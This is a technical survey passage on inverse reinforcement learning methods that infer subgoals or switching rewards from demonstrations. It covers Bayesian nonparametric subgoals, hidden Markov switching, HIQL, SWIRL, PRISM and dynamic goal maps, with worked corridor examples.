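In a timing test on a 400-state grid, Michini and How's subgoal method took 15.3 seconds to prepare and 0.21 seconds per round of sampling. Three single-reward methods took about half a second to prepare and between 1.2 and 3.3 seconds per round. Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, gives total times of 17.4 seconds for the subgoal method and 16.9 seconds for the fastest of the others, in an example chosen to make these two comparable. The subgoal method loses its advantage when a long recording covers many states but contains only one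 goal.

The restriction also assumes that the demonstrator reaches every subgoal before the recording ends. If the recording of a walk to the water stops at cell 4, the method can't identify the water as the goal and selects a cell along the way instead. Šošić and colleagues add that the restriction can rule out a simpler explanation, such as a single goal that two recorded routes head towards but neither reaches.

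### Grids, a quadrotor and a toy car

Michini and How first tested the method on a grid where a simulated agent headed for three subgoals in turn. The inferred subgoal locations converged to the correct ones, but some labels were still unsettled after 100 rounds because certain steps brought the agent closer to more than one subgoal.

In another test, the agent had a single reward that depended on its distance from six landmarks. The subgoal method matched the recorded actions about as well as the single-reward methods did, even though its assumptions did not hold in this test. Only the subgoal method succeeded in the third test, the looping task described earlier.

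Michini later applied the method to recordings of real movement. A person carried a switched-off quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, along a path with four corners. The method found a subgoal at each corner, and a quadrotor then flew the path using the subgoals as waypoints. When the person moved the quadrotor between the corners of a square in random order, the method again found the four corners. As a shortcut, it compared the observed velocity with a velocity pointing straight at each candidate subgoal instead of computing values.

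The same shortcut worked fairly well on 1,000 recorded steps by pedestrians crossing a busy hall. The method found the four places where most of them were going, plus a fifth that Michini attributes to noisy velocity data.

Michini also tested a version of the method for continuous movement on recordings of a toy car making right turns of three sizes, intending each size to be a separate subgoal. The number of subgoals the method found depended on $\beta$, the assumed reliability of the driver's choices. When $\beta$ was below 10, it found one subgoal. Between 10 and 60 it found about three, and above 60 it found more because it treated small errors as intentional.

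Michini points out that the same recording could have come from a driver who was trying to repeat a single turn and did it badly, in which case one subgoal would be correct. The recording alone doesn't determine whether the driver had three goals or one goal and poor control, so the number of subgoals inferred depends partly on the researcher's choice of $\beta$.

### Shuffling the steps

Shuffling all the steps in a recording wouldn't change the probability of any way of dividing them into subgoals. The model multiplies the likelihoods of the steps, which gives the same product in any order, and the Chinese restaurant process doesn't depend on their order either. Statisticians call such data exchangeable.

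Suppose one animal starts in cell 4, goes to the water, then to the nest, and returns to cell 4. Another also starts in cell 4 but visits the nest before the water. Both make the same twelve moves in a different order, so the model gives the same result for both. It can identify the two places but not which one the animal wanted first.

Hesitation causes a similar problem. One animal might make two direct round trips between the nest and the water. Another might make only one, going forward, back and forward again between each cell and the next on the way out, then walking straight home. Both records contain the same 24 steps in a different order, so the model can't distinguish two purposeful trips from one hesitant trip.

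Michini and How consider it an advantage that the model ignores order, because loops need no special treatment and the result doesn't depend on where each demonstration starts. Ignoring order is reasonable if the aim is only to locate the subgoals, but it is a serious weakness when predicting what the agent will do next. Šošić and colleagues show that the model's probability for each subgoal in a new situation depends only on how many steps it has already assigned to that subgoal. After a round trip in the corridor, the water and the nest have equal counts, so the prediction is close to a coin toss, as it was for memoryless labels, even when the animal has just left the nest.

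Michini and How also suggest following the subgoals as waypoints in their recorded order. This worked for the quadrotor, but the subgoals are still inferred without using that order. The approach also requires a recording with a clear order, so it doesn't extend easily to several demonstrations that visit different places at different times.

### Tying subgoals to places or times

Šošić and colleagues changed both the policy and the way steps share subgoals. They changed the policy because the ordinary Boltzmann formula can make a state look like a probable subgoal for reasons unrelated to the agent's aims. An agent gets more reward from a subgoal that is close, or in a corner that is hard to leave, which widens the gaps between action values and makes the observed actions seem more deliberate. For a simple upward path on a grid, they found that the formula gave corners and border cells implausibly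 high probabilities of being subgoals.

Their solution is to rescale the action values in each state:

$$Q^{\bullet}(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - \min_{a'} Q(s,a')}{\max_{a'} Q(s,a') - \min_{a'} Q(s,a')}$$

The best action now scores 1 and the worst scores 0, regardless of the reward's size or distance. With $\beta = \ln 9$, the best action is always nine times as likely as the worst. In the corridor, this gives the water and nest components the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that we have been using.

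To bring back order and location, they replaced the Chinese restaurant process with a version based on distance. Each item links either to itself or to another item, and nearby items are more likely to link. All items connected by links share a subgoal. Šošić and colleagues use this idea in two ways:

- **Places.** The items are states, and the distance from one to another is the expected number of steps needed to get there. Each state has one subgoal, so the policy is stationary and can't represent the round trip in the corridor.
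- **Times.** The items are steps, and the distance is the time between them. The same cell can have different subgoals on different visits, but steps taken close together tend to share one.

The data also influence the links. When a link would merge two groups of steps, $C_1$ and $C_2$, the sampler multiplies its prior weight by

$$\frac{L(C_1 \cup C_2)}{L(C_1)\,L(C_2)}$$

where $L(C)$ is the probability of all the actions in a group, averaged over the possible locations of one shared subgoal. In the corridor, let all seven cells be equally likely candidates, and let an animal standing on a subgoal between the two ends step either way with probability 0.5. If the animal steps right from cell 3 and then right from cell 4, the ratio is 1.37, which favours a shared subgoal. If it turns back at cell 4, the ratio is 0.63. That is weak evidence for a change of goal, and a strong preference for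 linking consecutive steps can outweigh it. Several steps left in a row would be much harder to explain as a slip.

Šošić and colleagues tested the place-based version in randomly generated worlds with 100 states and 10 actions, where the demonstrator chose the best action nine times out of ten. When only a few states had rewards, both this version and Michini and How's method learned better policies than single-reward methods. As more states received rewards, Michini and How's method became much worse, while the place-based version still outperformed all the others. It also did better than a method that found subgoals without using location and then assigned each state to the subgoal of the nearest recorded step.

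These results show that location helps with prediction, but they don't show that the method found the demonstrator's goals. When rewards were spread over many states, the demonstrator pursued one broad reward, so there was no sequence of subgoals to find. The method could still do well because, by giving each state its own subgoal, it can reproduce any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state.

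The researchers tested the time-based version more directly. A person guided a robot arm by hand through eight tasks, and the researchers marked the intended subgoal at each moment. The median distance between the inferred and marked subgoals was, on average, more than 70 percent lower than with Michini and How's method. In most tasks this distance was about the width of a grid cell, or one centimetre. Some paths crossed themselves repeatedly, as in a drawing of a flower, so timing was essential for separating the strokes. Errors were largest near changes of subgoal, where the researchers' markings were partly a matter of judgement.

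The time-based version assumes that goals persist, but it doesn't learn which goal usually follows which. Even if a demonstration contains many trips between water and nest, the model doesn't learn that the nest is the likely next goal after a visit to the water.

### Skills and constraints

A single rewarded state can't describe every part of a task. In 2015, Ranchod and colleagues gave each segment of a demonstration a more general reward function and treated the segments as reusable skills. According to Šošić and colleagues, their model combines a switching rule with a beta process, a prior that allows different demonstrations to include different skills from a shared set. This flexibility requires a lot of computation, because every round of sampling involves several rounds of inverse reinforcement learning.

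In *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Noseworthy and colleagues keep the simple subgoals but add constraints that apply only to part of the demonstration. A constraint requires some feature, such as the distance between a tool and a pipe, to stay close to its average value in that part. The model forbids moves to states that violate the constraint.

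A simulated robot learned from one demonstration of moving a clamp along a straight pipe. It then attempted the task on three new pipes, one with a 90-degree bend, one with a 180-degree bend and one with several bends, from 100 starting positions each. With both subgoals and constraints, the robot succeeded in 95 to 100 of the 100 attempts on each pipe. With subgoals alone, it succeeded every time on the straight pipe but never on the new ones. Adding more subgoals didn't help, because a list of points along one pipe doesn't describe how to follow another.

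On a simpler task, moving around a semicircular obstacle, extra subgoals did bring the path closer to the demonstration. A row of subgoals can therefore imitate a rule such as "stay near the wall". The number of subgoals isn't a reliable count of the things an agent wants, since it also depends on what else the model can express.

### How people infer subgoals

Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, tested whether a subgoal model could predict how people, too, divide other people's behaviour into parts. They showed 29 adults a map of a warehouse with nine items and three delivery points. Each job had one or more hidden lists of items to deliver. Workers could also pick up extra items if this added no steps to their route, so passing an item didn't prove that it was on a list. For each of 22 jobs, participants saw eight paths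 and inferred how many lists there were and what was on them.

The model groups whole paths using the Chinese restaurant process and gives each group an ordered list of subgoals. Across all possible lists, the model's probability that a list belonged to the job had a correlation of 0.973 with the share of participants who selected it. The correlation was 0.644 for a model that analysed each path separately, 0.495 for one that assumed workers intended to collect every item they passed, and 0.267 for a count of how many paths passed the items on a list.

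In one job, every path took a detour to pass item 5 but also passed other items. For both participants and the model, the most likely list was item 5 alone. In another job, no path included a detour, but participants still identified the two correct lists, presumably because the same items appeared too often to be a coincidence.

The fit is impressive, but the participants had learned the rules and knew there were hidden lists to find, so the study doesn't show that people look for subgoals spontaneously. It also gives little support for labelling each step independently, because the successful model kept each path together and its subgoals in order.

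### Means and ends

A warehouse worker picks up an item in order to deliver it. Philosophers call picking up the item an instrumental goal, because the worker wants it for the sake of something else. A final goal is one that an agent wants as an end in itself. The distinction affects what the agent will do when circumstances change, and it is relevant to whether an inferred component is a subagent.

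Suppose an animal starts in cell 4 of the corridor, walks left to the nest in cell 1 and then walks right to the water in cell 7. It may have gone to the nest to check on its young, or only because a lever there turns on the water. In the first case, we can describe its behavior with two subgoals, one after the other. In the second, we can use a single reward for drinking if the state also records whether the water is on. With the rescaled policy, the animal's nine steps have a probability of $0.9^9 = 0.39$ under either description, provided that the first one switches subgoals at the nest.

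Michini and How's model would represent the nest and the water in the same way, as states with a reward of $c$, so it cannot represent that the animal wants one for the sake of the other. The model also does not use the order of the visits, which would be a weak clue because a means comes before its end. Šošić and colleagues' time-based version keeps the order, but an animal might visit the nest first just because it was nearer. The constraints in Park and colleagues' model are ambiguous too, since an agent may stay away from a wall because it dislikes the wall or because a collision would delay it.

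Nakahashi and colleagues assume that every subgoal is a means to a later goal. In their model, each action subtracts 2 points, and reaching the destination adds 100 points once the worker has completed all the subgoals. The subgoals have no value of their own, so even if a worker enjoyed visiting item 5, the model would treat the visit only as part of the delivery.

To tell the difference, we would need to change the connection between the means and the end. If we left the water on permanently, an animal that had visited the nest only for the lever should go straight to the water once it learned of the change. An animal that wanted to see its young should still go to the nest.

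## Rewards that switch during a demonstration

The subgoal models can find the nest and the water, but they don't learn that a trip to one usually follows a trip to the other. A hidden Markov model adds this information through a switching rule that makes each label depend on the one before.

### A chain of hidden labels

The model has a starting distribution $p$, a switching matrix $\Lambda$ and one policy $\pi_k$ per component. Component $k$ is active at the first step with probability $p_k$. If component $j$ is active now, component $k$ is active at the next step with probability $\Lambda_{jk}$, so each row of $\Lambda$ adds up to 1. The joint probability of a sequence of labels and the actions is the product of the starting probability, the switching probabilities and the action probabilities.

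Suppose the animal in the corridor leaves the nest, takes three steps right and then takes three steps left. Both components are equally likely at the start, and the active one has a 0.9 chance of staying active at each later step. If the water component is active throughout, the probability is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^5 \times 0.9^3 \times 0.1^3 = 0.0002$$

If the nest component takes over after the third step, it is

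$$0.5 \times 0.9^4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^6 = 0.0174$$

The second explanation is 81 times as probable. The switch divides its probability by 9, because a factor of 0.1 replaces one of 0.9. But the switch also makes three unlikely steps likely, which multiplies the probability by $9^3 = 729$. After only one step to the left, the two explanations would have been equally probable.

With six steps and two components, there are only 64 possible sequences of labels, so we could check them all. A 500-step recording with three components has more than $10^{238}$, which is too many to check.

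### The forward and backward passes

The forward–backward algorithm sums over all these sequences without listing them. It relies on the chain structure, in which the earlier labels give no further information about the later ones once we know the label at step $t$.

The forward pass computes $F_t(k)$, the probability of the actions up to step $t$ together with label $k$ at that step:

$$F_1(k) = p_k\,\pi_k(a_1 \mid s_1) \qquad\qquad F_t(k) = \pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)\sum_{j} F_{t-1}(j)\,\Lambda_{jk}$$

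The backward pass starts at the end and computes $B_t(j)$, the probability of all the later actions if the label at step $t$ is $j$:

$$B_T(j) = 1 \qquad\qquad B_t(j) = \sum_{k}\Lambda_{jk}\,\pi_k(a_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})\,B_{t+1}(k)$$

Multiplying the two and dividing by their total gives the responsibility of component $k$ for step $t$:

$$P(z_t = k \mid \tau) = \frac{F_t(k)\,B_t(k)}{\sum_j F_t(j)\,B_t(j)}$$

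In the example, the forward pass begins with $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ for water and $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ for the nest. At the second step, the value for water is $0.9 \times (0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1) = 0.369$. The table shows the water component's responsibility for each step, computed first from the steps so far and then from the whole walk.

| Step | Direction | Using the steps so far | Using the whole walk |
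|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 2 | Right | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | Right | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 4 | Left | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 5 | Left | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 6 | Left | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At the fourth step, a slip can't be distinguished from a change of goal using the forward pass alone. The next two steps, both to the left, make a change much more likely, and the backward pass uses them to update the estimate for the fourth step. The amount of computation grows with $nK^2$ for a recording of $n$ steps, instead of $K^n$.

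The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of labels by replacing the sums in the forward pass with maxima. Here that sequence is three water labels followed by three nest labels, and its probability given the steps is 0.76.

If the policies and the switching matrix are unknown, expectation-maximisation can estimate them. The E step is the forward–backward algorithm. In the M step, each reward is again a single-reward problem, but the responsibilities now weight individual steps instead of whole demonstrations. The update for the switching matrix also needs the probability of each pair of neighbouring labels:

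$$P(z_{t-1}=j,\, z_t=k \mid \tau) = \frac{F_{t-1}(j)\,\Lambda_{jk}\,\pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)\,B_t(k)}{\sum_i F_t(i)\,B_t(i)}$$

The new $\Lambda_{jk}$ is the expected number of switches from $j$ to $k$, divided by the expected number of steps at which $j$ was active and another step followed. For this walk, the expected counts are 0.98 switches from water to nest and 2.98 such water steps, so the estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.33. The estimate for switching from nest to water falls to 0.014, because the recording stops before the animal turns round again. A fitted switching matrix therefore depends partly on where the researcher cut the recordings.

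### A prior against flicker

If switching is likely under the model, the labels change back and forth often. Suppose a single stray step fits another label nine times better. With a 0.5 chance of staying, the label changes for that one step. With a 0.9 chance, the label stays the same, because switching to the other label and back makes the sequence 81 times less probable, which outweighs the ninefold gain in fit.

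The problem gets worse when the number of components isn't fixed in advance, because the method can also create nearly identical components and switch between them. Zhu and colleagues note that Dirichlet process mixtures often do this, which makes the results hard to interpret.

Surana and Srivastava (2014), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Switched Markov Decision Processes*, used a prior that favours staying, the "sticky" hierarchical Dirichlet process. It leaves the number of components open, as the Chinese restaurant process does, but it applies to the rows of a switching matrix. All the rows share one list of components with overall popularities $b_k$, so a switch from any component leads to another on the same list. An extra weight $\kappa$ favours the component that is already active. Before we look at any data, the expected switching probabilities are

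$$\mathbb{E}[\Lambda_{jk}] = \frac{\alpha\, b_k + \kappa\,\mathbf{1}[j=k]}{\alpha + \kappa}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=k]$ is 1 for staying and 0 for switching. With two equally popular components and $\alpha = 1$, the expected chance of staying is 0.5 when $\kappa = 0$ and 0.9 when $\kappa = 4$.

Given demonstrations and the settings of the prior, the method draws samples of the components, their rewards and the switching matrix. According to Zhu and colleagues, this takes so much computation that the method could be impractical for even a moderately large set of states. When the data are weak, $\kappa$ strongly influences the length of the inferred segments, much as the assumed reliability of the driver influenced the number of subgoals for the toy car. Because the chance of staying with a goal is the same everywhere, the prior can't make an animal more likely to change its goal at the water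 than halfway along the corridor.

### Switches that depend on the place

A year later, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, by Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, let the chance of switching between reward functions vary from state to state. One of its examples is a driver who plans to take the highway to lunch but changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect. Each part of the trip can be consistent with a single reward function even if the whole trip is not.

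Suppose that in the corridor, the water component switches to the nest component with probability 0.9 in cell 7, the nest component switches back with probability 0.9 in cell 1, and any other switch has probability 0.01. The twelve-step trip to the water and back then has a log-likelihood of −2.16, up from −5.05 when the chance of switching is 0.1 everywhere. We chose the state-dependent probabilities to suit the trip. A fitted model has to learn them, and learning a separate table for every state takes a lot of data.

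Nguyen and colleagues therefore offer two versions. One estimates a table for each state that the demonstrator visited. The other predicts switches from features of the state, written $\varphi_s$, using a form of logistic regression:

$$P(z_t = k \mid z_{t-1}=j,\, s) = \frac{e^{\omega_{jk}\cdot\varphi_s}}{1+\sum_{i \ne K} e^{\omega_{ji}\cdot\varphi_s}} \qquad (k \ne K)$$

The last component, $K$, gets the remaining probability. In one of their simulated worlds, an agent heading for a destination may give up and turn back when it meets a barrier. The first feature is 1 at a barrier and 0 elsewhere, and the second is always 1. With weights of −11 and 12, the exponent at a barrier is 1, so the agent keeps going with probability $e/(1+e) = 0.73$ and gives up with probability 0.27. Away from barriers the exponent is 12, and the agent almost never gives up. The rule also works at barriers absent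 from the demonstrations.

Using features greatly reduces the number of parameters. A model of 59 taxi trips in Singapore had two components, 193 road segments and two features: the taxi's speed and a constant. A full table would need 386 switching probabilities, while the regression needs four weights. One component represented driving straight to the destination, and the other represented making detours along certain roads. Under the fitted rule, drivers on the direct route were unlikely to switch at any speed, while drivers on a detour were likely to keep to it at low speed and to switch at high speed.

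This doesn't show that speed caused the changes. In the trip that the researchers describe in detail, the taxi was slow because it was climbing a slip road, and the component changed when the taxi turned off that road. A rule based on location could explain the trip equally well.

The method needs a known environment, a fixed $K$ and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Each M step adjusts the reward weights by gradient ascent and solves a planning problem again after every adjustment. Nguyen and colleagues ran the procedure from 20 random starting points. Zhu and colleagues describe the method as limited to linearly solvable environments, a special class in which planning reduces to linear equations. This appears to be a mistake, since Nguyen and colleagues list such environments as a future extension.

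### How HIQL solves for the rewards

In hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), Zhu and colleagues returned to a single switching matrix for all states, with $K$ fixed in advance. HIQL starts from the observed policy and works back to a reward that would produce it, using a technique that Kalweit and colleagues published in 2020. Most other methods guess a reward, compute its policy, compare that policy with the data and adjust the guess.

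To compute an estimate $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$ of a component's policy, HIQL includes each recorded step with a probability equal to the component's responsibility for it. It then counts how often each action occurs in each state among the included steps.

With $\beta = 1$, the Boltzmann formula links these frequencies to the action values. For any two actions $a$ and $b$,

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \ln\hat\pi(a \mid s) - \ln\hat\pi(b \mid s)$$

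As before, $Q(s,a)$ is the action's reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. HIQL takes the value $V(s')$ of a state to be the value of the best action there. Now define a quantity that combines the log-frequency with the future value:

$$\mu(s,a) = \ln\hat\pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Writing each $Q$ in the first equation as a reward plus a discounted future value gives $r(s,a) - \mu(s,a) = r(s,b) - \mu(s,b)$. The difference between $r$ and $\mu$ is therefore the same for every action in a state. If there are $m$ actions, averaging over the other $m-1$ gives

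$$r(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \ne a}\big(r(s,b)-\mu(s,b)\big)$$

Each action supplies one such equation, so a state with $m$ actions has $m$ linear equations in $m$ unknown rewards:

$$M\,r(s,\cdot) = M\,\mu(s,\cdot), \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\frac{1}{m-1} & \cdots \\ -\frac{1}{m-1} & 1 & \cdots \\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots \end{pmatrix}$$

HIQL solves the equations for a state's rewards by least squares, updates $Q$ with the new rewards and moves to the next state. Because each $\mu$ depends on values in other states, HIQL sweeps through the states repeatedly until it meets a stopping rule. The solution is in closed form only for one state at a time.

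The equations don't have a unique solution. Every row of $M$ adds up to zero, so adding the same number to all the rewards in a state changes nothing. The general solution is

$$r(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + c(s)$$

with one free number $c(s)$ per state. Standard least-squares routines return the smallest solution, in which the rewards in each state average zero.

For the water component, which steps right with probability 0.9 in every cell, this solution gives a reward of 1.10 for stepping right and −1.10 for stepping left, wherever the animal is. Under this reward, the animal likes moving right and the water has no special value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a different choice of $c(s)$ gives a reward of 1 for stepping right into the wall at the water, 0 for stepping right anywhere else, and between −0.3 and −1.7 for stepping left. Both rewards produce the same policy, so a reward map from HIQL depends partly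 on the solver's convention for choosing $c(s)$.

If the animal never took an action in some state, that action has a frequency of zero there. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any implementation has to replace such zeros with a small positive number.

Zhu and colleagues report that the technique can be several orders of magnitude faster than maximum entropy methods, because it solves the planning problem only once, rather than for every candidate reward. Sampling steps adds some noise, so HIQL lacks exact EM's guarantee that the likelihood never decreases. HIQL has no sticky prior, but the researchers start the switching matrix with about a 0.95 chance of staying with the current reward.

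HIQL also has a version for unknown environments, which replaces the transition probabilities with running averages over the recorded next states. The researchers used it for mice choosing between two water spouts and defined the state as the last three choices and their outcomes, which gives 64 states.

The probabilities in the switching matrix don't depend on the animal's location or on how long the current component has been active. A component is as likely to be replaced after 200 steps as after two. With a 0.9 chance of staying at each step, a component is active for ten steps on average, but the most likely length is one step. This describes thirst poorly, because thirst builds up. A chain can imitate a gradual build-up by passing through several components with the same reward, but then $K$ is no longer the number of goals the animal has.

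### Recent history in SWIRL

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, extended the model in two ways. In their method, SWIRL, the next label depends on the current state as well as the current label, as in Nguyen and colleagues' method. Each component's reward can also depend on the last $L$ states instead of only the current one:

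$$P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, s_t) \qquad\qquad r_k(s_{t-L+1},\ldots,s_t,\,a_t)$$

The maze experiment provides a reason for the second change. Because of the 90-second limit on water, arriving at the port was worth more to a mouse than staying there. A reward that depends only on the current location gives arriving and staying the same value, but one that depends on the last two locations can distinguish them. It still can't represent the timer, because it gives the same value to a mouse returning after a moment and one returning after ten minutes if both have just come from the neighbouring location.

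SWIRL handles history by treating each sequence of $L$ states as one larger state. If there are $|S|$ original states, each place in the sequence can hold any of them, so there are

$$\underbrace{|S|\times|S|\times\cdots\times|S|}_{L\text{ times}} = |S|^L$$

combinations. The 127 maze positions become $127^2 = 16{,}129$ at length two, about 2 million at length three and 260 million at length four.

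Sheng and colleagues argue that this growth limits $L$ to small values in practice. The figures overstate the problem for a maze, however, because a mouse can only move to a neighbouring position. With four actions per position and no randomness in where they lead, at most $127 \times 4^3 = 8{,}128$ histories of length four can occur. This may be why Ke and colleagues could fit a model with histories of length four. Fitting took two to three hours on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for length two on an older one. The number of possible histories still grows exponentially, by a factor of up to four with each extra step.

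A component that uses history can also reproduce behaviour that would otherwise seem to require switching. In the corridor, the previous cell shows which way the animal was going, so a single component with $L = 2$ can keep walking in the same direction and turn round at each end. If it takes the expected step with probability 0.9, the trip to the water and back has a log-likelihood of −1.26, better than either two-component model above. One component with a habit of going straight on might then explain the data better than two components with goals. The number of components a researcher finds can therefore depend on how much history each one can use.

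SWIRL takes the demonstrations, the transition probabilities, $K$ and $L$ as inputs. It fits the starting probabilities, the switching rule and the rewards by combining the forward–backward algorithm with gradient methods. To update a reward, it runs 100 rounds of planning and then traces the effect of each reward value back through all of them.

Ke and colleagues describe HIQL and Nguyen and colleagues' method as special cases of SWIRL. This is true of the models' structure, since removing history and place from SWIRL leaves the same kind of chain as in HIQL. But their reward solvers differ, so the simplest version of SWIRL can give different rewards from HIQL on the same data. SWIRL can also work with a solver that doesn't need the transition probabilities. In a simulated test, that solver gave noisier reward maps but still found the main high-reward areas.

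### A recurrent network in PRISM

A fixed window of recent positions can't capture a slow build-up of thirst or frustration. In a test world designed by Sheng and colleagues, an agent's chance of giving up rises by 0.15 with each barrier it meets, up to a maximum of 0.9, and the barrier count resets when the agent changes goal. The current position and label don't show how many barriers the agent has met, and the last few positions may not either.

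Their method, PRISM, replaces the switching matrix with a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal summary at every step. At step $t$, the network takes in an observation $\varphi_t$ and outputs a weight $f_t(k)$ for each component. The responsibility combines this weight with how well the component's policy predicts the action:

$$P(z_t = k \mid \tau) = \frac{f_t(k)\,\pi_k(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_j f_t(j)\,\pi_j(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

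Given the network's weights, the labels at different steps are independent, so a forward–backward pass is unnecessary. The M step trains the network to predict the responsibilities. It also solves for each reward with the same technique as HIQL, using the responsibilities directly as weights instead of sampling steps.

The E step now takes time proportional to $nK$ instead of $nK^2$, but with three components this saves little time. On the maze data, each round of EM took 1.92 seconds, including 0.03 for the E step and 1.8 for the three reward problems. Fitting the whole model took about five minutes on a laptop graphics processor.

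The drawback is that PRISM has no backward pass, so with the recurrent network, the responsibility for a step depends only on that step and the ones before it. In the six-step walk, the first left step would remain ambiguous even after the animal had gone left twice more.

PRISM also has no built-in preference for keeping the same label from one step to the next. To stop labels from switching too often in the maze, the researchers added two penalties for changes in the network's output between steps. They describe these as regularisers, not as a prior over sequences of labels. Because training with these penalties no longer maximises the likelihood alone, the exact EM argument doesn't fully cover it.

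The network's input causes a more serious problem. In the experiments on grids and mazes, the observation $\varphi_t$ is the current state and action, so the network can use the action to choose the component that is supposed to predict it. In the corridor, it could put all its weight on the water component whenever the animal steps right and on the nest component whenever it steps left. Every step would then get a probability of 0.9, and the "probabilities" of the two directions would add up to 1.8. Twelve random steps would have a log-likelihood of $12\ln 0.9 = -1.26$, although a correct model of coin tosses would give $-8.32$.

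Using the previous action instead would avoid this. The smoothness penalties probably limit the effect in the maze, but Sheng and colleagues set them to zero in their other experiments. They also tried a variant in which the label depends on the previous label and the previous observation, and report a comparable log-likelihood but less interpretable reward maps. The advantage may therefore not come mainly from the current action, although they call these results preliminary and give no figures.

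Like HIQL, PRISM requires a finite list of states, and each component's reward depends only on the current state and action. PRISM's network adds flexibility only to the switching. HIQL's switching matrix for three components has six free probabilities, which a researcher can read directly. PRISM's network typically has about 50,000 parameters, so it is hard to tell why it predicts a change of goal.

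### Planning without switches

HIQL's equation for $Q$ contains the component's own reward, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but not the switching matrix. Each component's policy therefore suits an animal whose goal never changes, even when the switching matrix makes a change likely within a few steps. In the corridor, a water component that is active at the nest has only a $0.9^5 = 0.59$ chance of staying active for all six steps to the water.

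Suppose instead that the component took account of this and counted only the rewards it could collect before the first switch. The equation would be

$$Q_k(s,a) = r_k(s,a) + \gamma\,\Lambda_{kk}\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q_k(s',a')$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a 0.9 chance of staying, each step of delay would multiply the value of a reward by 0.81 instead of 0.9. Suppose an animal in cell 4 must choose between a full drink in cell 7 and three quarters of a drink in cell 3. Without foresight, the full drink is worth $0.9^3 = 0.73$ and the smaller one $0.75 \times 0.9 = 0.68$, so the animal goes right. With foresight, the values are 0.53 and 0.61, so it goes left. An observer who used HIQL's equation would wrongly infer that the animal preferred the smaller drink for its own sake.

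SWIRL and PRISM make the same assumption. SWIRL computes each component's values separately, with no switching term, and PRISM uses HIQL's equation. Surana and Srivastava's method very probably makes this assumption too, because it models each simple behaviour as a standard Markov decision process, which has no term for leaving that behaviour.

Nguyen and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent plans without accounting for future switches, and they defend this assumption. In their model, switches can depend on features such as traffic speed, which a driver discovers only on reaching a road. A driver who doesn't know these features in advance, or how they vary, can't include the switching probabilities in a plan. This argument is reasonable for traffic, but it doesn't justify the version of the model that uses a table of switching probabilities that depend only on the state. It is also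 less convincing for a mouse that has made the same trip many times and could have learned that its thirst fades after a drink.

The assumption also makes the computation easier. An animal with full foresight would care about what it is going to want next, so its values would combine all the components:

$$Q_k(s,a) = r_k(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\sum_j\Lambda_{kj}\max_{a'}Q_j(s',a')$$

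The water component's policy would then depend on the nest component's reward and on the switching matrix. The M step would no longer split into separate single-reward problems, and a solver would have to find all the rewards and the switching matrix together.

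## Rewards that are active at the same time

In all the switching models, a single component determines each step. But a mouse can be thirsty and tired at once, and both might influence the same step. Another group of methods therefore blends the rewards. Every component is always active, and its weight determines how much it contributes.

### Goal maps with changing weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, build the reward from a few "goal maps". A goal map $u_k$ gives every state a reward, and $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the map's weight at step $t$:

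$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s)$$

In the corridor, one map could have a reward of 1 at the water and the other a reward of 1 at the nest. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the water is four times as rewarding as the nest. As the animal drinks, the weight on the water map could fall and the weight on the nest map could rise.

Using a few maps keeps the problem small. A separate reward for every state and step on a 5 × 5 grid over 50 steps would take 1,250 numbers, while two maps and their weights take $(25+50)\times 2 = 150$. The method also assumes that the weights change slowly, following a random walk:

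$$\alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \epsilon_{k,t}, \qquad \epsilon_{k,t} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Under this prior, a change of size $d$ in one step lowers the log-probability by $d^2/2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a rise of 1 in a single step lowers it by 50, while the same rise spread evenly over ten steps lowers it by 5. In the two-component hidden Markov model with a 0.9 chance of staying, a switch lowers the log-probability by $\ln 9 = 2.2$ compared with staying, however different the two rewards are.

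At each step, the agent follows the Boltzmann policy for the current blend of rewards and plans as if that blend were permanent. The switching methods make the same assumption about the active component. There is no separate $\beta$, because larger weights already make the behaviour more deterministic.

Ashwood and colleagues fit the model by starting with random maps and weights, then alternating between two steps until the estimates settle. In the first step, they hold the weights fixed and adjust the maps by gradient ascent to make the recorded actions more likely, with a penalty on large map values. In the second, they hold the maps fixed and adjust the weights to increase the log-probability of the recorded actions plus the log-probability of the weights under the random walk. They choose $K$, $\sigma$ and the other settings by testing predictions on held-out demonstrations.

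In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, the weight on water gradually fell while the weight on home rose. The method recovered both maps and both weight curves accurately from 160 demonstrations. However, a model with three maps predicted held-out data as well as a model with two, so predictive accuracy alone was not enough to identify the number of goals.

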